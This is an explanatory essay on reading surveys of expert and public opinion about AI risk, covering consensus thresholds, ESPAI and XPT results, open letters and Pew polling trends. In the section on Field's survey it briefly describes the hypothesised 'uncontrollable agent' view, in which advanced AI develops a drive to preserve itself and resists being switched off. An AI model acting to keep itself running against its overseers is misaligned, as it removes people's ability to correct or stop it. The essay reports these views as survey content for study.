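Suppose 60 of 100 researchers say that AI could cause a catastrophe. They are a majority, but not a consensus under a 75% threshold. If their probability estimates range from 1% to 90%, they disagree widely about how likely it is. If 30 of them sign an open letter, a newspaper may report that scientists have united behind a warning, although 70 of the 100 have not signed it.

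### Thresholds in Delphi studies

Researchers often use the Delphi method to help a panel of experts reach agreement. The experts fill in a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again, sometimes over several rounds. In medicine, where a panel's conclusions can affect how doctors treat patients, researchers need a rule for deciding when the panel agrees.

Most Delphi studies in the health sciences define consensus as the percentage of experts who agree. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, found this definition in 81% of the 287 studies they reviewed. Common cut-offs were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49). *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review of 100 randomly chosen studies, found that 98 set out to assess consensus but only 72 defined it. The median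 threshold in that review was 75%, according to *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention*, which adopted the same figure for its own panel. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* mentions another review in which thresholds ranged from 20% to 100%.

The 75% threshold for consensus is only a convention. It is useful mainly because researchers commit to it in advance. Otherwise they could look at a result of 68% and decide that two thirds is enough.

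Even when the threshold is set in advance, other choices affect the result. Schifano and Niederberger describe a study that applied a 75% cut-off to rating scales with three, five and nine points. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least, perhaps partly because the scales differed in how many points counted as agreement. The wording of the statements also matters. In the stroke study, the researchers revised any statement that failed in the first round and sent it out again. Revision can make a statement more accurate, but it can also make it vague enough for everyone to accept.

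Respondents to surveys such as ESPAI answer once, without seeing other people's answers, and the surveys set no threshold for consensus. A 75% threshold is stricter for these surveys than for a Delphi study, because respondents have no chance to revise their answers towards agreement.

### The same median, with and without agreement

When survey answers are probabilities, a common measure of their spread is the interquartile range, the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the ordered list and the one three quarters of the way up. In a group of nine people, it is the distance between the third and seventh answers. The range covers the middle half of the answers and leaves out the extremes.

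| Group | Answers (%) | Median | Middle half | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 | 5% | 4% to 6% | 2 points |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 20, 30, 50, 90 | 5% | 1% to 30% | 29 points |

"Experts put the risk at 5%" is an accurate headline for both groups, but only group A agrees.

The 2023 ESPAI respondents were much more like group B. On the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, the medians were 5% or 10%, and the interquartile ranges were 19, 19.9 and 29 points. The general version had a median of 5% and a range of 19 points, so its upper quartile must lie between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of respondents therefore gave a probability of roughly 20% or more, while half said 5% or less.

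### Two majorities that overlap

ESPAI's question on the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence produced a majority on each side of the debate. Of the respondents, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a probability of at least 5%, but 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

A reporter who writes that most AI researchers are optimists is describing many of the same people as one who writes that most see a real danger of catastrophe. Grace and colleagues report that 48.4% of the optimists, or about a third of all respondents (0.683 × 48.4%), gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 58.6% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. In total, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

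Respondents who see AI as dangerous are no longer a majority when the cut-off is a higher probability of harm. Only 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and about one in ten gave them at least a 25% chance.

Whether there is a consensus also depends on the question. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 38% on the impact question, 41% on the version with a 100-year limit, 47% on the general version and 51% on the version about loss of control. The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe is therefore literally true for only one of the four wordings. For that wording, the margin of error is almost 4 points, so the true share could be slightly below half even without non-response bias.

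### "At least 10%" and "more than 10%"

"At least 10%" and "more than 10%" can give quite different counts because many people choose round numbers. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 49 answer below 10%, 15 answer exactly 10% and 36 answer above it. Then 51 see a chance of at least 10%, but only 36 see a chance of more than 10%.

Grace and colleagues write that up to 51.4% of ESPAI respondents estimated a "greater than 10%" chance, but their chart labels the same figures as the share who gave "10% or higher". The chart's wording must be the correct one, because 661 people answered the version about loss of control and their median answer was 10%, so at most 330 of them (49.9%) can have given more than that. For this version, it is accurate to say that a majority gave at least 10%, but not that a majority gave more than 10%.

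*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) repeats the mistake when it describes the ESPAI result as roughly 40% of respondents giving more than a 10% chance.

### Four months of paid debate

The XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, tested whether 169 experts and superforecasters would agree more after hearing each other's arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the tournament was meant to produce consensus estimates, and participants could earn money for persuading others.

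Experts and superforecasters did not reach a consensus on the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they mostly kept to their earlier views.

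The size of this disagreement depends on how one measures it. The medians are less than 3 percentage points apart, and both groups thought extinction by AI unlikely, but the experts' median is eight times the superforecasters'.

Members of each group also disagreed with one another, so neither 3% nor 0.38% was a figure that a whole group shared. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* discusses the superforecasters' answers about extinction by AI before the end of 2030. Their median was 0.0001%, but first-round answers ranged from 0% to 21.9%. For 2100, most of the AI experts' answers fell between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

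Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would soon prove a forecast for 2100 wrong. In support, they found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These people also overestimated how worried others were.

Some participants blamed the format instead. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and should have concentrated on a few central disagreements. Others thought written comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects. According to a reader of the Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The tournament shows that months of debate can fail to produce agreement, but a better-designed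 debate might produce more of it.

Forecasting records have not settled the matter either. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on them. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so identifying the most accurate forecasters would not show which view to trust.

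The two groups did agree on something practical. Both treated AI as a priority for additional spending on reducing catastrophic risks.

### Do experts disagree because some know less?

Field looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements and said how well they knew various technical terms.

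Respondents who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own tended to think that humans could always turn it off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those who expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself tended to want more attention to catastrophic risks. Field calls these worldviews "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

His evidence shows that certain beliefs go together, with correlations of at least 0.25, but not that experts fall into two separate camps. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly between the two views, with many in the middle.

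The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, which cannot be right, because the other 37% knew at least a little about it.)

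Field concludes that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining such concepts. This assumes that learning about them makes people more worried, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from one fellowship in Cambridge, with which Field was affiliated. Participants in the XPT had months to learn the other side's arguments and still disagreed, which gives some reason to doubt that unfamiliarity is the main cause of the disagreement.

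One statement did pass a 75% threshold, with 77% of respondents agreeing that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But with only 111 respondents, the margin of error is about 8 points. Also, 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", so at least 20% agreed with both statements (77 + 43 − 100). They may think that AI's critics exaggerate a danger that researchers should still take seriously. Reporting only the 77% would make the field look more alarmed than it is.

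### A majority on a different question

Another result above the 75% threshold comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its president led a panel of 24 researchers who examined 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel's report also drew on a survey of 475 people. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the survey's finding that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

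Similarly, 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Neither result measures how dangerous people think AI is, because both questions were about methods. Someone who doubts existing methods may still expect a new one to produce AGI within ten years, or fear that people will misuse weaker systems. The 76% is therefore not evidence that experts dismiss catastrophic risk.

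In the same survey, 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. They may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so this result does not necessarily show a consensus for caution.

The survey's respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) warns that this could bias the results on robots and other "embodied" AI, which 31% of respondents chose. Respondents also chose whether to answer the questions on ethics and safety, and from those answers the report describes a "growing consensus" that AI development needs to match ethical and social values. A single survey can't show that a consensus is growing without an earlier result to compare it with.

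### Signatures without a denominator

A survey team knows how many people it asked, but the organisers of an open letter usually know only who signed, not how many people saw the letter and decided against it. Five hundred AI researchers signing a warning would be half the field if there were 1,000 researchers, but 2.5% if there were 20,000, which is about how many were invited to take ESPAI in 2023.

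It is also hard to tell why people did not sign. They may disagree with the letter, dislike one phrase in it, worry about their employer's reaction or never have heard of it.

The statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023 shows that some serious experts worry about extinction, but not how common that worry is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers checked signatures by email or personal contact, and no leaders from Meta had signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center's *Statement on AI risk* says the aim was to open up discussion and make it widely known that a growing number of experts shared these concerns.

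A signature is also weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks extinction is, since Ruth, who puts the chance at 2%, could sign the 2023 statement alongside someone who puts it at 50%.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, launched a more demanding statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most mental tasks. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000. Because members of the public could sign, the increase shows that the statement was spreading but doesn't show that a larger share of experts supported it.

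Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, presents the statement and an American poll as signs of a "growing global consensus". In the poll, 64% thought that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. That is a clear majority, but it is below 75% and comes from one country. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% who supported the current unregulated development, but the remaining 95% could include people who want fast development with some rules, and people with no opinion.

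The 2025 statement also makes the meaning of consensus a practical problem. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. If 60% of AI researchers say that it will be safe, there is a consensus under a majority rule but not under a 75% threshold. If their estimates of the probability of disaster also range from 0.01% to 30%, there is no consensus under a rule that requires similar estimates. The one-sentence statement does not specify a rule or who counts as a scientist.

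### Which claims survive

The table applies two of the definitions to ESPAI's 2023 results.

| Claim | Share of respondents | Majority | 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreading false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% | Yes | Yes |
| AI manipulating public opinion deserves such concern | 79% | Yes | Yes |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 70% | Yes | No |
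| Good outcomes are likelier than bad ones | 68% | Yes | No |
| Extremely bad outcomes have at least a 5% chance | 58% | Yes | No |
| Extremely bad outcomes, extinction or disempowerment have at least a 10% chance | 38–51% | On one wording | No |
| Faster AI progress would be best for humanity | 38% | No | No |

Among these, concern about false information has the strongest claim to consensus. It would pass even an 80% threshold, and in the UCL comparison both researchers and the British public put disinformation among their top three harms.

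The claim that safety should get more priority has the widest support of those that bear on catastrophe. In ESPAI, 70% of respondents agreed with it, and Field's 77%, the priorities of both XPT groups and the 2023 statement are broadly consistent with it. People with very different estimates of the danger can accept it. But ESPAI's definition of safety research included work on making AI systems easier to understand, so some of the 70% may not have been thinking of extinction.

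Most researchers also seem to agree that catastrophe is possible. At least 64% of ESPAI's respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above zero, though the published figures don't show whether the total reaches 75%. There is no similar agreement on how probable catastrophe is. ESPAI's answers vary widely around the 5% median, and the XPT's two groups still differed by a factor of eight after months of debate.

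## What counts as a significant shift

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the share who were more concerned as 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. A newspaper could report that concern has risen by 15 points since 2021, that it hasn't changed since 2023, or that it is rising again after a dip.

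Checking such a claim means asking three questions:

- Is the difference larger than chance would produce?
- Did both surveys measure the same thing?
- Is the change large enough to matter?

Statisticians judge significance only by how likely a difference is to arise by chance. A difference is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 1 in 20 comparisons would show one at least that large when opinion had not changed. A half-point change between two random samples of 100,000 people would be significant, though few people would care about it, while even a 9-point change between two random samples of 200 would not be.

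### Testing the difference between two polls

The test for two proportions divides the difference between two shares by its standard error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √( d₁ × p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + d₂ × p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂ )

Here p is the share in each poll, n the number of respondents and d the design effect. The difference is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Pew's margins of error already allow for weighting, so readers can work out the design effects from them. For June 2025, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) gives 5,023 respondents and a margin of 1.6 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.38 points, so the design effect is about 1.34, the square of 1.6 ÷ 1.38. For June 2026, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives 3,488 respondents and a margin of 1.8 points, which makes the design effect about 1.18. The test of the rise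 from 50% to 52% is then:

z = 0.02 ÷ √( 1.34 × 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 5,023 + 1.18 × 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 3,488 ) = 1.63

The rise is not statistically significant. If opinion had stayed the same, a gap of at least 2 points would still turn up about one time in ten. That doesn't prove opinion stayed the same, because the data fit anything from a tiny fall to a rise of more than 4 points.

When the margins of error for two surveys are known, the margin on the change between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, here √(1.6² + 1.8²) = 2.4 points. The table applies this formula to other parts of the series. The surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023 each had a margin of 1.4 points.

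| Period | More concerned than excited | Change | Margin on the change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to summer 2023 | 38% to 52% | +14 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Summer 2023 to June 2025 | 52% to 50% | −2 | 2.1 | No |
| June 2025 to June 2026 | 50% to 52% | +2 | 2.4 | No |
| Summer 2023 to June 2026 | 52% to 52% | 0 | 2.3 | No |

The 2023 jump in concern was seven times its margin of error, happened within eight months, and makes up nearly all of the rise since 2021. Concern has therefore risen since 2021 but has been flat since 2023, so "concern keeps rising" is not a fair summary of the whole population.

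Reporters sometimes give the change in a lead instead. Concern led excitement by 40 points in 2025 and by 43 in 2026, a change of 3 points rather than 2. The margin of error on this change is about 3.2 points, so it isn't significant either. A lead has a wider margin of error than a single share because a sample that happens to include too many people on one side is likely to include too few on the other, as Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains for election polls.

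### Rounding and repeat respondents

The verdict on 2026 is less certain than it looks because Pew rounds to whole numbers. The 2-point rise could be as small as 1.1 points (50.4% to 51.5%) or as large as 2.9 points (49.5% to 52.4%), and a rise of 2.9 points would be significant.

The test also assumes that the two polls questioned different people, but Pew draws all its samples from one panel. In December 2022 it invited all 12,448 active members, and 11,004 responded, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*. In summer 2023 it invited all 12,932 active members, 571 of whom had joined that year, and 11,201 responded, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2023). Even if all 571 newcomers and all 1,444 people who had missed the December survey responded in 2023, about 9,200 people, or 82% of the 2023 respondents, must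 have answered both surveys.

When the same people answer twice, some of the chance error is the same in both polls and cancels out. Suppose that 82% of two equally large samples overlap and that people's two answers correlate at 0.5. The margin of error on the change then shrinks to 77% of its usual size (√(1 − 0.82 × 0.5) = 0.77), from 2.0 points to about 1.5. The ordinary test is therefore too strict for samples that overlap like this. With enough overlap between 2025 and 2026, the 2-point rise could be significant, but checking this would require data on individual respondents.

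### Did Pew measure the same thing?

In 2021, Pew's concern question began by explaining that AI programs learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". By December 2022, both the explanation and the words "computer programs" were gone from the question. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that the explanation had moved to the question just before, about how much people had heard of AI. It was still there in summer 2023 and in the June 2025 survey by Pew Research Center (2025). In the questionnaire released by Pew Research Center (2026), the concern question comes first and has no explanation before it.

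These changes can't explain the 14-point jump, because the question and the one before it were the same in December 2022 and summer 2023. The comparison with 2021 is less secure because the wording changed. The share rose by only 1 point, so the new wording either made little difference or hid a real change. Dropping the explanation in 2026 could also have moved the result by a point or two, which is enough to matter for a 2-point rise but not a 14-point one.

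Pew also changed how some people answer. Its panel was fully online until June 2024, but 181 people answered by telephone in 2025 and 126 in 2026, about 3.6% of respondents each time. If speaking to an interviewer made these people 20 percentage points more likely to say they were concerned, the overall result would rise by only about 0.7 points (0.036 × 20), or slightly more or less after weighting.

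A harder problem is that a word's meaning can change between surveys. Castro, a commentator, told TechNewsWorld that people in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies", since nobody was yet asking consumers about large language models. If he is right, the series shows that Americans feel worse about whatever they now call AI, but not that they have turned against the voice assistants of 2021.

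Growing awareness of AI can't explain the jump by itself. According to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% to 33%. In December 2022, people who had heard a lot were less concerned than people who had heard a little (31% against 39%), so a shift from the second group to the first should have lowered concern slightly. Instead, concern rose to 47% among those who had heard a lot and 58% among those who had heard a little, according to Pew's findings as quoted by OODA Loop.

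The polls can't show what caused the jump. In the months between them, GPT-4 came out, two open letters about AI's dangers were widely publicised, and there was a great deal of news coverage. The whole country was exposed to all of this at the same time, so there is no unexposed group for comparison.

### Age groups that moved in opposite directions

Concern among all adults was the same in 2026 as in 2023, but not among all age groups:

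| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% | −2 |

McClain and Park put the rise in concern among young adults in their headline. Their article doesn't discuss the fall among people aged 50 to 64, which is almost as large and just as steady.

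In 2025, Pew's sample included 761 people under 30, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The full sample was smaller in 2026, so the margin for this group was probably about 5 points. If it was also 5 points in 2023, the margin for the change from 2023 to 2026 is about 7 points, and the 13-point rise is well outside it. The 8-point rise from 2025 to 2026 only just exceeds its margin of about 6.5 points.

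Both results look weaker given the number of possible comparisons. If a researcher tests 20 independent groups in which nothing has changed, the chance that at least one will show a "significant" change is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The same problem arises with many polls. According to Pew's guide to the margin of error, about 30 of the 590 national polls on the 2012 presidential race would be expected to miss by more than their margin through chance alone. Those misses may get the most attention because they seem to show something new.

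The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With four age groups, each result must pass at the 1.25% level, which requires a z of about 2.5. The latest one-year rise among under-30s has a z of about 2.4 and narrowly fails. The rise since 2023 has a z of about 3.6, which would pass even with 60 tests, enough to compare every pair of the six years in all four groups.

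The under-30 group also changed between 2023 and 2026, as about a quarter of the people in this 12-year age band turned 30 and younger people replaced them. For this turnover alone to produce a 13-point rise, the newcomers would have to be 52 points more concerned than the people who left (13 ÷ 0.25). Turnover may explain some of the rise, but most of it must reflect changed opinions.

A difference between groups within one poll can also be too small to be significant. In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The margin of error on that gap is about 3 points, so the poll does not show that either party is more worried.

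### When a change is large enough to matter

Pew also asks whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Even if the earlier survey had a margin of error of 2 points, the margin on the change would be less than 3. The share also rose among those who gave a definite answer, from 77% to 83%, so undecided people making up their minds doesn't fully explain the rise.

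Whether a 7-point change matters depends on how the figure is used. It amounts to one adult in 14, which could be important to a party planning a campaign on jobs. But a majority already expected job losses in 2024, so the change doesn't affect a claim about what most Americans think. A small change can also seem important because it crosses a round number. McClain and Park write that a majority of under-30s are now more concerned than excited "for the first time". That majority is 55%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true share could be barely half.

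The share of people expecting job losses rose in every age group, from 12 points among under-30s to 3 points among people aged 50 to 64. Over the same two years, the share of 50- to 64-year-olds who were more concerned than excited fell by 9 points. A trend in one attitude to AI is therefore a poor guide to the trend in another.

### Asking the same people again

Pew's published percentages show only the net change. A 14-point rise in concern could mean that 14% of people became more concerned than excited and nobody moved the other way, or that 30% did and 16% moved the other way. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to match each person's earlier and later answers.

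The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on its ten-point scale, first in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, and the Institute calculated a weighted average from each panelist's answers. Among people who took part both times, the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

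Individual forecasts changed more than the averages did. While 74% of participants stayed within a point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. More than a quarter changed their forecasts substantially, but many of these changes cancelled out in the averages.

The Institute also reports the level that each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose level 8, "technology of the century", rose from 38% to 53%. A 15-point rise sounds far more dramatic than 0.20 on a ten-point scale, but a small change in someone's probabilities can change their most likely level. Suppose an expert gives 45% to level 7, 40% to level 8 and 15% to level 9, and later gives 40% to level 7 and 45% to level 8. Her most likely level rises from 7 to 8, but her average rises only from 7.70 to 7.75.

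Matching rules out that the average rose because different people answered, but it doesn't show why the respondents changed their minds. Nine months of AI progress is an obvious explanation, but repeatedly answering detailed questions about AI may also have influenced them. People who stayed on the panel may also differ from those who left. The Institute's summary gives no margin of error for the changes, so readers can't tell how much of the experts' 0.20 change might be chance.

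### One hour at Harvard

A shorter interval between surveys leaves less time for other influences. In March 2026, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an event on the dangers of AI. Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause extinction. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

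*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey at an event attended by about 180 people, of whom 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people. On the question about extinction or disempowerment from "unimpeded" AI development, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

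If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, the chance of at least 29 out of 35 going up would be about 1 in 17,000. A survey of two separate groups could easily have missed this shift. If the answers had a standard deviation of 30 points and each group had 89 people, the margin of error on the change would be almost 9 points, so a rise of 6.4 points would not have been significant. Matching each person's two answers removes the large differences between people from the comparison.

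The size of the effect depends on how one summarises it. The median rose by 20 points, from 50% to 70%, more than three times as much as the mean. People picked from seven ranges, and the researchers treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median could only jump from one midpoint to the next. On a separate question, agreement that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose by 3 points, from 93% to 96%, but the share who agreed *strongly* rose by 12, from 73% to 85%.

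Something about the event almost certainly caused the change, since little else can have happened to the audience in an hour. But there was no control group, such as an audience that heard an unrelated talk and answered the same questions twice. The arguments may have persuaded people, or people may have felt that a higher number was the expected answer after such a talk. Kestin and Soares take people's increased confidence as evidence that their beliefs really changed, but someone giving the expected answer might also report more confidence. The researchers did not survey the audience again weeks later, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

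Another weakness is that forty people who answered before the event have no matched answer from afterwards. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the matched results exaggerate the effect.

The researchers found the largest shifts among people who knew little about the subject. Nine of the 15 in this group raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The researchers acknowledge that two people are too few to show that experts react differently. People rated their earlier knowledge only after the event, which may have changed how much they thought they had known.

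### A fall in the mean with no change in the median

Whether a survey shows a shift can depend on whether it reports the mean or the median. In ESPAI, the survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues report that the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The median was 5% in both years, and AI Impacts notes that it was the same in 2016. A reporter could use the mean to write that researchers' fears had fallen by about a third in a year, or the median to write that they hadn't changed in seven years.

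Round-number answers helped keep the median at 5%. In 2022, 48% of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, so the median was close to jumping from 5% to 10%. In 2023, only 38% did. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the margin of error on this 10-point fall is about 4.5 points, so the fall is larger than chance would produce.

The survey had also changed whom it invited. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to half of the authors at two conferences, and in 2023 to authors at six venues. This change probably doesn't explain the fall, because on the questions Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences held very similar views to the whole sample.

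However, fear of extinction does not seem to have fallen. The means barely changed on the general question about extinction or disempowerment (15.7% to 16.2%) and on the version about loss of control (20.5% to 19.4%). If they had fallen in the same proportion as the mean for extremely bad outcomes, they would have reached about 10% and 13%. Few people answered these questions in 2022, but the samples were large enough to make falls of that size unlikely.

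The mean probability of extreme outcomes, good or bad, also fell slightly. Researchers' answers had apparently moved towards the middle of the range, which is different from becoming more optimistic.

Their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive changed much more. The combined forecast for a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The answer format can't explain this change, because even the group whose format produced later dates put the event 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

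## When pessimism about AI is classed as a problem

In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, 2026). A government minister who wants people to use more AI might call that a problem, and so might a psychologist who treats anxiety. An AI safety researcher might see the AI as the problem instead. All three could accept the 52% figure and still disagree, because each has a different rule for deciding when worry becomes a problem.

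The table sets out five such definitions, and the rival view that the worry is sound and the risk itself is the problem.

| Definition | Who uses it | Measure | Hidden premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Many AI researchers | Gap between the public's views and experts' views | Experts are right, and knowledge explains the gap |
| Obstacle to adoption | Governments and companies that promote AI | Low trust or low use | More use would be good |
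| Anxiety or phobia | Some sociologists and psychologists | A score above a cut-off | The cut-off marks excessive fear |
| Miscalibration | Forecasting researchers | Gap between people's estimates and good forecasts | Somebody has good forecasts |
| Harm to the holder | Researchers who study fear and health | Distress, lost sleep or lost function | Worry about AI causes the distress |
| Sound response (the rival view) | Critics of the other definitions | The size of the risk | The risk is large enough to justify the worry |

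### Do people worry because they know too little?

In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 10.7% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", so 54.7% mostly blamed misunderstanding, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Another 29.1% answered "somewhat", so a reporter could also write that 84% of researchers attributed people's concerns at least partly to misunderstanding, or that only 11% attributed them almost entirely to it.

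The question does not specify which concerns it covers or whose they are. Some respondents may have had film robots in mind. But in the same survey, 86% of the researchers asked thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. People can also judge the effects of AI research without understanding it. A translator who can't explain how a language model works may still be right that she will lose her clients to it.

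The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) found that AI researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public. Modhvadia, a researcher, explained the term in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* as the assumption that people distrust AI because they know little about it. If that assumption is right, better information should make them trust it more.

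O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the UCL survey, call this explanation flawed. Researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms from a list, which would be surprising if the public's fears came from ignorance. The team also recommends scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology with a political or financial stake in it. In their survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Those researchers may know more about the products, but they also have more to lose if people reject the technology.

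The list of harms is weaker evidence than it looks. People can tick "disinformation" because they have read about it in the news, without knowing how common it is. Researchers and the public also differed widely on AI's benefits, and a lack of knowledge could explain some of that gap.

Other surveys give better reasons to doubt the deficit model:

- Education does not seem to remove pessimism. In a November 2025 poll of 1,090 American adults, described in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 61% of graduates trusted the information that AI provides, compared with 41% of people with a high-school education or less. But at every level of education, between 52% and 59% expected AI to make society worse over the next 20 years.
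- Values matter. *What governs attitudes towards AI* surveyed 3,524 American adults and linked their attitudes to cultural values such as individualism, which a lesson on neural networks is unlikely to change.
- Some people have more reason to worry than others. Modhvadia said that Black and Asian people in Britain were much more concerned about uses such as facial recognition in policing, and that such tools affect minority communities disproportionately.

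Ignorance may still play a part. Education, for example, is only a rough measure of how much people know about AI. A direct test would be to give accurate information about AI to a random half of a sample and then compare the two halves' concern. The information might even increase concern, since the least worried researchers in Field's survey were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety.

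### Distrust as a barrier

Governments that expect AI to bring growth tend to treat distrust as an obstacle. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) quotes Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, as saying that too often "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation". He promised not to repeat that mistake and said that the government must inspire confidence. It could do so by making AI safer or by advertising it. Either would count as success if the measure is trust, but only making it safer would reduce the danger.

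People who use AI more often tend to trust it more. In the NORC poll, 80% of people who used AI every day in their personal lives trusted its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other. The poll can't show which comes first, because people who already trust AI are more likely to start using it.

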